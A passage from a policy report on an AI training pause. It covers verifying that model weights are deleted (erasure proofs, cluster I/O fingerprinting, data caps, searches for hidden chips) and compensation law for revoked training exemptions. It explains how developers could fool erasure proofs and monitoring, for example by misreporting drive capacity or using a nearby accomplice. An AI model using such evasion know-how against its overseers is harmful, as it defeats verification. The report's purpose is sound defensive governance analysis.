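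Overwriting a 30-terabyte drive at 250 megabytes a second takes about 33 hours, and technicians can overwrite all 1,600 drives at once. Some organisations used to overwrite disks up to 39 times, which the NIST draft discourages because the extra passes add little protection. A bigger problem is that overwriting can miss a drive's spare capacity. In the draft's example, a drive contains 1,024 gigabytes but lets its user reach only 900. The other 124 could hold 62 billion weights, or 3% of the example model. That fragment would probably be useless as a model, although leaking 124 gigabytes of medical records would be serious. A leftover encryption key is more dangerous than a fragment of the weights because it could make the whole encrypted model readable.

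According to *Security of IoT Device* (2022), the most reliable way to check a flash drive is to read every physical block, but this takes far too much time and money for ordinary use. Another day or two of reading is justified for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Getting access to the spare blocks is harder, since the drive's controller has to allow it.

Physical destruction avoids most of these questions. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding or pulverising drives unless they hold only the least sensitive data, because each fragment of a modern drive can store so much. Melting the drives is safer than either method. At an assumed price of $600 each, replacing the 1,600 drives would cost about $1 million, which is less than five hours' rent for the example run.

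### Proofs of secure erasure

Cryptographers have found a way for a device to prove that it has erased its own memory. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed the basic version in 2010:

1. The verifier generates as many random bits as the device can store.
2. The device writes them over everything in its memory.
3. The device sends all the bits back.
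4. The verifier checks that they match.

Nobody can compress truly random data. A device that secretly keeps k bits of old data therefore has no room for k of the new bits and has to guess them. It guesses correctly with a probability of

2^(−k).

For 100 hidden bits, that is less than one in 10^30, and faster computers don't improve the odds. To save bandwidth, the device can return a short checksum of the data instead of all of it, but the proof then depends on assumptions about how much the device can compute.

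The proof also requires the verifier to know exactly how much memory the device has. If the verifier thinks the 1,024-gigabyte drive has only 900, the drive can pass the test and keep 124 gigabytes of old data. A small program in read-only memory must carry out the exchange, and the hardware must be unaltered. Perito and Tsudik point out that software can't give such a proof if someone has altered the hardware. This is a serious limitation here, because the developer owns the machines and employs people who could modify them.

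The device must also have no outside help. Otherwise it can send the random data to another computer, keep its old contents, and fetch the answers when the verifier requests them. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaces the ban on communication with a time limit. The verifier requests randomly chosen blocks of memory and times each reply, so a computer that is too far away can't supply the answers in time. In another version, the verifier sends only a short seed, which the device uses to compute a chain of linked values that fills its memory. Recomputing a missing value takes long enough for the verifier to notice.

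These protocols were designed for small, cheap devices, and their timing checks would work poorly on a data-centre drive. A flash drive may take 100 microseconds to answer, long enough for a signal to travel through optical fibre to a building 10 kilometres away and back, so an accomplice in the next rack could easily respond in time. Inspectors would do better to unplug the drive and test it on their own equipment. But filling a 30-terabyte drive and reading it back would take about 67 hours, so melting it would be simpler.

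These proofs are more useful for parts that the owner wants to keep, such as the small controllers inside servers, which could hide a 32-byte key. But even a perfect proof covers only the device that received the random data. The result would be the same if an engineer kept a copy of the weights on a second drive in a desk.

### Searching for copies that nobody declared

Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and argues that a state that has deleted a model may be unable to convince another state that it has. Tamper-proof logs are not enough, because someone can reconstruct weights from a chip's physical side effects, such as its power use, and the developer has the best access to the chips. As a fallback, Barnett proposes monitoring what the developer runs and watching for weights leaving its systems, but this fails if a copy left before the monitoring began.

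It is therefore better to control copying from the start of the run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes strong security to keep weights inside one data centre, which inspectors then watch closely. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe equipment for this in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Taps on every data cable record a hash of everything that enters or leaves, and an auditor can later demand the original data and check it against the hash. A gateway removes signals that someone might hide in the timing or headers of messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device. The taps can't detect a drive that someone carries out in a bag, so guards would still have to search people at the door.

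A cap on outgoing data would be a cheaper safeguard. With a cap of five gigabytes a day, sending out the example model would take 800 days, or 200 if compressed. Both are longer than the whole run, which lasts 146 days. Staff could still export hundreds of millions of words of transcripts a day.

Monitoring computation can detect someone using a copy of the weights, but not someone storing one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats a declaration as complete if it leaves out no large cluster and no large use of one, so a complete declaration could still omit a drive holding the weights. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a data centre with verifiable records of nearly all its work can support a claim that no significant forbidden job ran there. Those records don't cover sites that lack the equipment to produce them.

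Such sites could be hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the necessary facilities get smaller. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, but the 50 H100s needed to run the uncompressed example model draw only about 35 kilowatts before cooling. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but hundreds of thousands or more of the rest have no known owner.

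A search that finds nothing is still evidence. Suppose inspectors start with a 10% suspicion that a copy survives, and a search would find it half the time. After one unsuccessful search, the chance that a copy survives is

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5.3%.

Three independent searches would reduce it to 1.4%. But searches are rarely independent, since a drive at someone's home would escape network logs, building inspections and electricity monitoring. Interviews and whistleblower rewards add a different kind of evidence, because the people who made or moved a copy know about it. These methods work less well if only one person knows about the copy.

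### Chemical weapons, smallpox and chips

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that inspectors can verify the destruction of what governments declare. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the convention, which took effect in 1997. International inspectors stayed at the destruction plants to watch the work and check the quantities. Scher and colleagues report that countries also declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them.

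The Chemical Weapons Convention gave countries ten years to destroy their stocks, with a possible extension to April 2012. Russia and the United States, which had the largest stocks, both missed the extended deadline. The other governments let them continue with closer reporting. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Destroying weights should not require such long deadlines, because technicians can erase and melt 1,600 drives within weeks.

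Syria is the more worrying precedent. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. Contractors and foreign governments had destroyed the entire declared stockpile by January 2016. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, and international investigators held the government responsible. Syria had either kept an undeclared stock or made more. The convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

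An honest declaration can also be wrong, because the holder may have forgotten what it has. In July 2014, an FDA scientist clearing a cold-storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found 12 boxes containing 327 old vials, six of which were labeled "variola", the smallpox virus. The FDA had taken over the laboratory in 1972, and apparently nobody had checked the boxes. Officials destroyed the six vials in February 2015 while World Health Organization staff watched.

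A developer could easily forget a snapshot of the weights in an old cloud account. The authority should let holders report late discoveries without penalty, because otherwise anyone who finds a forgotten copy has a reason to say nothing.

Chips are easier to account for than either vials or weights. Under Article V(7), the Technical Body must oversee their destruction by methods it has approved, and each destruction goes on a certificate. Owners may not salvage or resell parts without permission. Because few factories make AI chips, inspectors can compare the totals:

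chips made = chips still in use or storage + chips destroyed.

Comparing the number of chips made with the number accounted for shows whether any are missing. There is no such total for weights, because someone can make another copy in an hour without a factory. Even a thousand destruction certificates would not show how many copies remain.

### What destruction buys

If a developer still has the recipe, data and chips, destroying the weights delays it by the time it takes to train the model again. For the dangerous model that scored 101 after 3 × 10^26 FLOP, retraining would take 88 days and cost about $420 million in rent if no snapshots survived. The delay shrinks as training methods improve. The table uses the lowest and highest estimates of yearly efficiency gains that Barnett cites, 3-fold and 60-fold.

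| When retraining starts | Yearly gain | FLOP needed | On 100,000 H100s | Rent | On 1,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Either | 3.0 × 10^26 | 88 days | $420 million | 24 years |
| After one year | 3 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 29 days | $140 million | 8 years |
| After one year | 60 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 35 hours | $7 million | 146 days |
| After two years | 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10 days | $47 million | 2.7 years |
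| After two years | 60 | 8.3 × 10^22 | 35 minutes | $120,000 | 2.4 days |

The 60-fold figures are an extreme case, since nobody knows whether such a rate could last two years, least of all during a pause that restricts research. The actual cost of retraining would also differ from the table. A developer that repeats a run can skip the experiments that failed the first time, but it may have to replace engineers who have left. The new model would have similar abilities to the old one but would not be identical to it.

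At first, destroying the weights helps mainly by making the dangerous model harder to obtain in secret. A developer or thief with a stored copy needs only 16 to 50 chips and could start running the model the same day. Without a copy, they would have to retrain it, which would take three months on a 70-megawatt cluster that inspectors would notice, or decades on hidden chips. If training efficiency rises threefold each year, secret retraining remains slow for several years. If it rises much faster, anyone with the recipe can soon rebuild the model on a small cluster, so destroying the weights causes only a short delay.

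## Compensation and investment-treaty claims after revocation

If the authority revokes the example run's exemption on day 90, the developer will have paid about $432 million in rent for an unfinished model. Whether the developer can recover any of that depends only partly on whether the authority was right to stop the run. A government can owe compensation even when it revokes a permit lawfully, but it can owe nothing to a holder it treated badly if the holder had no right that a court would protect.

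The developer can sue under the constitution of the country that stopped the run, if that constitution protects property. Foreign developers and shareholders may also be able to bring a claim under an investment treaty. In these treaties, countries promise to treat each other's investors fairly and usually let them sue before arbitrators instead of local judges.

### Permits and property in the United States

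The Fifth Amendment bars the US government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Some regulation counts as a taking, but a claimant must first show that it had a property interest.

American Pelagic Fishing failed at that step. The company spent about $40 million converting a ship, the *Atlantic Star*, into a giant freezer trawler for herring and mackerel, and obtained federal permits in 1997. Later that year Congress cancelled them, in a law whose limits on length and engine power affected only that ship. A trial court awarded the company $37.3 million. In *American Pelagic Fishing v. United States* (2004), an appeals court reversed the award. It held that the permits weren't property, since the holder couldn't sell them and the government could revoke them. The company owned the ship, but that gave it no right to fish in federal waters, because Congress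 had taken control of those fisheries in 1976.

An American exemption holder would be in much the same position. Once a statute forbids large training runs, owning the chips no longer includes a right to use them for one. The holder might still have a right to a fair hearing, but that right doesn't entitle it to compensation. A developer that started its run before the pause and received an exemption to finish would have a better argument for compensation, since it once had the right to train without permission.

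The weights are more likely to count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the government test data to get its pesticides registered. The Court found that the company could have a claim over data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when a statute promised confidentiality, but not over later data, because by then it knew how the government might use them. An authority that wants to put weights in escrow without paying should therefore state this in the exemption before training begins.

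A developer could reply with *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court required the government to pay for raisins it took from growers. The government had argued that the growers accepted the taking by choosing to sell raisins. The Court rejected the comparison with *Monsanto*, partly because raisins, unlike pesticides, aren't dangerous. The weights of a model that failed two tests are more like pesticides, but the weights of a harmless model, taken only because policy changed, might not be.

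### Germany's nuclear phase-out

German law also does not treat a permit as property in itself, but it does protect the plant that the owner operates under the permit. This distinction cost the German government about €2.4 billion.

In 2002 Germany decided to phase out nuclear power. It gave each plant a fixed amount of electricity it could still produce, much like a compute budget, but set no closing date. On 8 December 2010 a new parliamentary majority granted additional amounts, worth another 12 years per plant on average. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, parliament cancelled the additional amounts and set fixed closing dates. The power companies complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the court explains that it treated their losses separately.

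| Loss | Payment or other remedy? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 extra years granted in 2010 | No | A political grant that the companies hadn't earned and had held too briefly to adapt to |
| Electricity from the 2002 amounts that two companies couldn't produce before closing | Yes | The 2002 amounts made up for an earlier restriction, and competitors could use all of theirs |
| Investments made because of the extension, from 8 December 2010 to 16 March 2011 | Yes | Parliament itself had encouraged them |

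The Federal Constitutional Court found no expropriation, because the state had stopped the nuclear plants without acquiring anything. By that reasoning, an order to stop a training run wouldn't be an expropriation, but an order transferring the weights to a public laboratory might be. The court also accepted that parliament could react to Fukushima although the accident had revealed no new danger in German plants, because a change in public attitudes was enough, at least for a high-risk technology. A government could use the same argument to end exemptions after an accident at another developer.

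The ruling on investments is the most useful for exemptions. The extension had lasted only 98 days when the government announced its moratorium. The companies had no right to the 12 extra years, but they could still claim for money they had spent because parliament told them to expect those years. If an authority renews an exemption and soon reverses that decision, the holder would have a similar claim for what it spent after the renewal. However, the developer in the example run rents its chips, so it has less property on which to base a claim than the owner of a power plant.

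Parliament failed to correct the law by the deadline of 30 June 2018. Its 2018 amendment offered up to €1 billion in compensation, but companies would have learned the exact amounts only in 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. The amendment was to take effect once the European Commission approved it or issued a binding statement that it needed no approval, but the Commission sent only an informal letter. The Federal Constitutional Court held in *16th AtG Amendment* (2020) that the amendment had never taken effect and wouldn't have cured the violation anyway.

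The government settled in 2021. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. Greentech Media's *Germany settles nuclear phase out legal disputes for 2.9b* explains that Vattenfall and RWE received most of their money for electricity they could no longer sell, while the two smaller payments covered investments made after the 2010 extension. World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* reports that E.ON had put its total loss at €8.0 billion, so it recovered about 0.5%. FluxEnergie's *E.ON welcomes ruling by Federal Constitutional Court* contains E.ON's statement on the 2016 ruling, which mentions several hundred million euros of investment based on the extension, several times what the company received.

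As part of the deal, the companies dropped all their lawsuits, Nuclear Engineering International reported. These included Vattenfall's claim before arbitrators at the World Bank's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID). *Sweden*, a list of treaty cases kept by the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), shows that Vattenfall had claimed €4.7 billion in 2012. The settlement gave it 30% of that. The arbitrators never ruled on liability, so the case doesn't show that the phase-out breached a treaty. The claim may have made the German government more willing to settle, but the constitutional court had already required some form of remedy.

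### An order aimed at one company

In 2023, Denmark's Centre for Cybersecurity issued a security order requiring the network operator TDC NET to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from part of its fibre network. *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m* (Xu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Eastern High Court in Copenhagen called the order an expropriation under the Danish constitution and awarded TDC NET 80 million kroner, about $12 million, of the 195 million it had asked for.

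The court stressed that TDC NET had built the network in good faith since 2011, had to replace all of it, and was singled out by the order. Most revocations would also target one company. If other courts followed this reasoning, an authority would be safer changing a rule for every exemption than withdrawing a single one, even when only one training run is a problem. But the law that took away American Pelagic's permits also affected a single ship, and the company lost its claim because it had no property right. A developer's chances of compensation could therefore depend more on where it trains than on how the authority behaved.

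TDC NET also had an advantage that an exemption holder would lack, because it had started building ten years before the law that allowed such orders took effect in 2021. A developer training under an exemption knows from the start that the authority can revoke it.

### What investment treaties add

Investors usually rely on two protections in investment treaties. The first is compensation for expropriation, including indirect expropriation, where the investor keeps ownership but loses most of the investment's value or use. The second is fair and equitable treatment, which protects investors from arbitrary decisions, serious procedural unfairness and the defeat of their legitimate expectations. An expectation is more likely to be legitimate if the state made a specific assurance and the investor relied on it when spending money.

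States defend against these claims with the police-powers doctrine, under which a state owes no compensation for a genuine, non-discriminatory measure that protects health, safety or another public interest, even if the measure is expensive for an investor. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), arbitrators applied the doctrine to California's ban on a petrol additive, but they made an exception where the government had specifically promised not to regulate.

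These treaties protect only foreign investors. An American developer couldn't use one against the United States, but some of its foreign shareholders might. A Singaporean fund could sue under Singapore's trade agreement with the United States, whereas a Japanese fund has no comparable treaty. Older treaties may also give arbitrators little power. UNCTAD's *China* lists a $170 million claim by two Singaporean companies over phosphate mines, including China's refusal to renew licences at one of them. The arbitrators declined jurisdiction in 2023 because the 1985 treaty let them decide only how much compensation an expropriation required, not whether one had happened.

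### Tecmed and Chemtura

Tecmed, a Spanish company, bought a hazardous-waste landfill in the Mexican city of Hermosillo in 1996. The landfill's licence had to be renewed every year at the regulator's discretion, according to Legal Wires' *Case Study*. In November 1998 the regulator refused to renew it and ordered the landfill to close.

Tecmed was partly at fault. IISD's *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2018) lists the regulator's complaints, including that Tecmed accepted liquid and biological waste without the necessary permit and stored waste meant for another site. Tecmed had also agreed to move the landfill farther from the city but hadn't yet done so. The company replied that the real reason for the closure was political pressure, since residents had been protesting against the site.

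The arbitrators largely agreed with Tecmed in ICSID's *Tecnicas Medioambientales Tecmed S.A. v. The United Mexican States* (2003). They found that the breaches were too minor to justify closure, that the landfill posed no serious threat to health or the environment, and that Mexico could have let it operate until the move, so closing it at once was disproportionate. They ruled that Mexico had indirectly expropriated Tecmed's investment and treated the company unfairly, and awarded it about $5.5 million plus interest.

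*Tecmed* suggests that letting an exemption expire may not protect an authority from a claim. Mexico had the power to refuse renewal each year, but the arbitrators looked at why it had used that power. Later arbitrators have criticised the case's generous view of investors' expectations, so a new panel might not follow it. An exemption should still state that its holder has no right to renewal, and the authority should record its reasons for refusing one. A refusal based on a failed test would be much easier to defend than one based on an old paperwork breach that the authority raised only after a protest.

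The American company Chemtura sold seed treatments in Canada that contained the insecticide lindane. In 1998 the manufacturers agreed to stop selling lindane for canola. Canada's pesticide regulator then reviewed lindane's remaining uses and withdrew Chemtura's registrations in 2002 because of the risk to workers. A review board later criticised parts of the process, and the regulator repeated its assessment with the same result. Chemtura demanded about $80 million under the North American Free Trade Agreement.

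Chemtura lost every claim in 2010. The arbitrators found that lindane made up a small part of the company's Canadian business, so Chemtura hadn't lost most of its investment. They added that the regulator had acted within its police powers, without discrimination and out of concern for health and the environment. The procedural faults didn't amount to unfair treatment, especially since the company had obtained a new assessment. Chemtura also had to pay for the arbitration and half of Canada's legal costs. The year before the award, the parties to the Stockholm Convention had listed lindane for elimination, which made Canada's decision look even more reasonable.

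The argument that revocation affects only a small share of sales would also help an AI authority if the developer earns money from other models. It would help less against a start-up created for a single training run.

Investors can also lose claims over openly political changes. A tribunal in Stockholm rejected an energy company's claim for at least €22.7 million over Ukraine's cut to the guaranteed price for renewable electricity, according to UNN's *Ukraine wins arbitration in Stockholm on "green tariff"*. Spain lost one of many similar cases. UNCTAD records that two companies claimed €132.1 million and were awarded €30.9 million for unfair treatment, but not for expropriation.

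### National security as a defence

Many treaties have an essential-security clause, which lets a state take measures to protect its security without breaching the treaty, but how much the clause allows depends on its wording.

In 2005 Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed to lease satellite capacity to a start-up, Devas, for 12 years. The capacity used valuable radio spectrum. In 2011 the Indian cabinet cancelled the deal, citing the needs of the military and other public services. Deutsche Telekom of Germany and investors from Mauritius brought separate treaty cases against India.

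The treaty with Mauritius excused measures "directed to" the protection of essential security. In 2016 most of the arbitrators accepted that defence for 60% of the spectrum, the share they connected with military needs. They treated the cancellation of the other 40% as an expropriation and in 2020 awarded the investors $111 million plus interest. The German treaty required the measure to be necessary for security, and the arbitrators under that treaty rejected the defence entirely and awarded Deutsche Telekom about $93 million plus interest. Devas itself won $562.5 million from Antrix in a separate commercial arbitration, but Indian courts later found that the deal was based on fraud and set that award aside.

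Arbitrators might similarly excuse only part of a revocation made for mixed reasons, for example if the government cited security but then gave half of the freed computing capacity to a favoured developer. The authority can reduce that risk by recording the security reason at the time and taking no more than that reason requires.

Some newer treaties protect measures that a state itself "considers necessary". This wording leaves arbitrators little to review, and in 2024 it helped Colombia defeat a claim by American investors over a property development. It would suit an authority that acts on intelligence it can't disclose, but also one that invents a threat.

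*Huawei v. Sweden* may show how arbitrators treat security measures against a technology company. In 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator barred Huawei equipment from new 5G networks and required operators to remove the Huawei equipment they already used. Huawei's *Request for Arbitration* gives the removal deadline as 1 January 2025. Huawei claims 5.2 billion kronor, about $569 million, for discrimination, unfair treatment and indirect expropriation. Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden’s Request To Bifurcate Huawei’s 5G Ban Claim* (2023) reports that Sweden asked the arbitrators to rule on its objections first, but they refused because the objections overlapped with the main dispute.

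Huawei began the case in January 2022. The hearing ended on 5 December 2024, and ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) set June 2025 as the deadline for the last submissions. UNCTAD still listed the case as pending in July 2026, and no award has been reported since. The dispute has already lasted about twelve times as long as the example run.

### Why some claimants were paid

| Claimant | What helped its claim | What hurt its claim | Result |
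|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | The 2002 electricity amounts made up for an earlier restriction | The state has wide freedom to regulate nuclear power | €1.425 billion of €4.7 billion, by settlement |
| TDC NET | It built in good faith before the law existed | Renewed its deal with Huawei in 2020 | 80 million of 195 million kroner |
| Tecmed | Minor breaches and a planned move | Some fault and a one-year licence | $5.5 million |
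| Devas's Mauritian investors | A signed 12-year contract | Military need for the spectrum | $111 million plus interest |
| Chemtura | Flaws in the first review | A real health risk and a second review | Nothing |
| American Pelagic | A law that affected only its ship | A revocable permit | Nothing |

These disputes are well known, so they can't show how often claimants win. In these cases, specific promises hurt the governments' defence most, especially when a government withdrew a promise soon after investors had acted on it. An official who assures a developer that its exemption won't be revoked before its training run ends could create a similar expectation, so only the written exemption should set out what the holder may rely on.

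A company's breach weakened its claim only if the state's response was proportionate. Mexico lost to a company that had breached its permit. Canada, which had scientific evidence and gave the company another assessment, won even though the company had breached nothing. An AI authority that suspends a run, retests the model and hears the exemption holder would have similar evidence of fair procedure. Cutting the holder's compute budget instead of ending the exemption would also make it harder for the holder to show that it lost most of its investment.

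A limit that the investor knew in advance helped the United States more than it helped Mexico. Such a limit helps a government most when it is precise, such as a budget of 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP or a score of 98. A general power to refuse renewal allows a dispute about the government's motives.

### What the stopped run is worth

Suppose the example run received a 60-day exemption, then a renewal for the rest of the run, but a new law stops the run on day 90 even though the model has passed every test. If we ignore idle days during testing for simplicity, the developer's claim could be worth from $144 million to more than $2 billion.

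If the developer can recover only what it spent in reliance on the renewal, as in the German ruling on investments, it gets 30 days' rent, or $144 million. Recovering everything it spent on the run would give it 90 days' rent, or $432 million, and it can prove either amount with invoices.

A lost-profits claim asks instead what the unfinished run would have earned:

value = p × Σ profit_t / (1 + r)^t − cost to finish.

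Here p is the chance that the run would have succeeded, profit_t is the expected profit in year t after training, and r is the discount rate, which reduces the value of later and riskier income. The remaining 56 days of training would have cost $269 million. The claim for lost profits replaces the claim for past spending, because the profits would have had to cover that spending.

| Basis of the claim | Assumptions | Amount |
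|---|---|---|
| Spending since the renewal | 30 days at $4.8 million | $144 million |
| All spending | 90 days at $4.8 million | $432 million |
| Lost profits, cautious | One year of $1.5 billion, 50% chance of success, 25% discount rate | $331 million |
| Lost profits, optimistic | Two years of $1.5 billion, certain success, 15% discount rate | $2.17 billion |

The optimistic claim is more than six times the cautious one, though both assume the same yearly profit. Nobody could check the main assumptions, because the model was never finished. It might also have failed tests, or rivals might have overtaken it.

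Arbitrators have often refused to base compensation on speculative forecasts of income. Tecmed asked for $52 million based on future income, but it had owned and operated its landfill for little more than two years. The arbitrators instead started from the purchase price and added later investments and two years' profits. Metalclad, an American company, had built another landfill in Mexico, but local authorities prevented it from operating the site. It asked for about $90 million, and the ICSID tribunal awarded $16.7 million in 2000, based on what the company had invested.

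But other investors have received far more than they spent. UNCTAD lists an award of $164.6 million against Tanzania for cancelling a sugar and ethanol project on which the investors said they had spent $52 million. In *Tethyan Copper v. Pakistan* (2019), arbitrators awarded more than $4 billion before interest to a company that had spent a few hundred million on exploration and never got permission to build its mine. The arbitrators thought geological data and copper prices made the profits predictable enough. A frontier developer would make the same argument with sales figures from its earlier models.

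Past spending is a better measure of compensation for a revoked exemption than lost profits. Repaying it puts a blameless developer roughly where it was before it relied on the authority's decision, and the amount doesn't depend on how optimistic the developer's forecasts were. It also gives arbitrators little reason to decide how much profit a possibly dangerous model would have made.

Even this measure needs adjustments. After a change of policy, the developer might keep the unfinished weights for limited purposes. If they are worth $100 million to it, the claim for all spending falls from $432 million to $332 million. The developer may also have rented the cluster for the full 146 days. If it can rent the chips to someone else for 70% of what it pays, it loses another $81 million over the last 56 days. It shouldn't recover the full $269 million in rent for those days, because it would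 be choosing to leave the chips idle.

At 5% annual interest, a claim for $144 million grows to $223 million over nine years, about as long as Vattenfall waited.

### Terms in the exemption

The simplest protection for the authority is a term stating that revocation gives no right to compensation. The 2019 American permit for the Keystone XL oil pipeline let the president revoke it at any time at his sole discretion, and President Biden did so in January 2021. TC Energy, the pipeline's Canadian owner, demanded more than $15 billion under the former North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). In 2024 the arbitrators dismissed the claim because NAFTA no longer covered a decision made in 2021, so they did not decide whether the permit's revocation term would have defeated it.

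A no-compensation term may not bind a foreign parent company or shareholder that didn't sign it. The authority should therefore require the parent and every large shareholder to waive treaty claims before the exemption takes effect. Arbitrators might still refuse to enforce a waiver that covered discrimination or bad faith. A narrower term, which denies compensation only when the exemption expires or the authority revokes it for fault or danger, is more likely to be upheld and gives the holder fewer grounds for complaint.

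Staged approval would limit how much spending the holder can claim it made in reliance on the authority's approval. If the authority approves training only as far as the next test, each stage costs about $80 million, including two idle days. A holder that can claim only for spending since the last approval could recover at most that amount, compared with $144 million in the example. But lenders may be unwilling to finance a $700 million run that is never approved more than about two weeks ahead. The authority could approve three or four stages at once, though this would increase the possible claim.

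The developer could also rent chips in stages. Ten consecutive leases would leave it with less unused time after a revocation, but chip owners would charge more for the flexibility. If they charged 20% extra and the developer couldn't sublet unused chips, short leases would save money only if the chance of revocation were above about 37%. With a 2% surcharge, the break-even chance would be about 4%. A single long lease that allows subletting would probably be cheaper.

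### Bonds, insurance and a common fund

A bond protects the public if the developer can't pay. American surface-mining law requires companies to post one before they start digging, so that money is available to restore the land if they go bankrupt. A bond of $35 million, or 5% of the example run's rent, could pay for inspectors, secure storage and the destruction of drives, and would also cover a fine if the developer lied. It would not compensate a developer that loses its exemption without being at fault.

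Insurance could help that developer. Government agencies and private insurers already sell political-risk cover against expropriation, but policies commonly exclude losses from ordinary regulation or from the customer's own breach, so a developer would need a policy written for exemptions. If an insurer put the chance of a policy-based revocation at 5% per run and expected to pay $350 million for each one, it would have to charge at least $17.5 million per run, or 2.5% of the rent.

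Revocation by a new law is hard to insure because one law could end every exemption on the same day. An insurer would owe $7 billion if twenty runs were stopped halfway, and nothing in a year without such a law. Insurers charge high premiums for this kind of risk or refuse to cover it. They are better suited to covering mistakes about single runs, such as a revocation that a court later overturns.

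A common fund has the same weakness but wouldn't need to make a profit. If each of 20 holders contributed 1% of its rent, the fund would have $140 million, nearly enough for one claim like the one in the example. Holders would have some reason to watch one another, although a payment for a blameless revocation doesn't depend on anyone's misconduct. If parliament or Congress ended all the exemptions at once, the treasury would have to pay whatever the law required.

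### A treaty clause barring claims

Governments that agree on a pause could bar investment-treaty claims over revoked exemptions. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, set a precedent by letting members block investors' arbitration claims over tobacco controls. Governments negotiated that provision while the cigarette maker Philip Morris was suing Australia and Uruguay.

The clause would have to change existing treaties as well as govern new ones. Leaving a treaty is often too slow, because many treaties protect existing investments for years after a country withdraws. Germany left the Energy Charter Treaty, which Vattenfall had used, in December 2023, but investments made before then stay protected for 20 years. Countries that join the pause can agree to amend the treaties among themselves, but they can't remove rights they have given to investors from countries outside the pause.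 A developer might therefore try to route its ownership through one of those countries.

The United States and China have no investment treaty in force with each other, so the clause would matter more as other countries joined the pause. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and some investors who bear those costs will have treaty rights.

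A complete bar on compensation claims would be hard to justify. The clause could instead exclude claims where an exemption expired or was revoked because of the holder's fault or a danger. If an exemption was revoked because policy changed, compensation could be limited to what the holder had spent since the last approval. Claims of discrimination or bad faith could go to a standing panel with access to secret evidence, because an ordinary investment tribunal might have no experience with training logs and might take years to understand the technical dispute.

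### Whether immunity would invite arbitrary revocation

The main objection to all these limits is that an authority that never pays compensation will revoke exemptions too easily, because officials check their reasons when they might have to pay $432 million. It might end a training run to please a competitor, punish a company that criticised the government, or avoid a difficult news story. Developers would expect this and hurry to finish their runs, or move to a country that offers better protection.

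However, liability would tend to make officials with a limited budget wait too long before revoking an exemption. On the earlier assumptions, a model that fails two independent tests still has a 7% chance of being harmless. If the authority had to pay all past rent whenever a revoked model turned out to be harmless, the expected cost of a revocation would be $30 million after two failed tests and $233 million after one. But the authority would pay nothing for leaving a dangerous model in training, since the people harmed would bear that loss.

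Compensation also does little to restrain officials if the national treasury pays it years after those responsible have left. A quick hearing, published reasons and a court that can restore the exemption would restrain them sooner. A developer whose training run resumes after 14 days loses $67 million in rent but can still finish the model, and that chance may be worth more to it than a judgment nine years later.

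If the authority pays nothing when it revokes for danger but $144 million when it revokes for a change of policy, it also has a reason to describe every change of policy as a danger. The court or panel should decide for itself which ground the evidence supports, and order payment if the authority claimed danger but the evidence points to a change of policy. If it finds that officials knowingly invented a danger, the holder should recover everything it spent, and no term in the exemption should prevent that.
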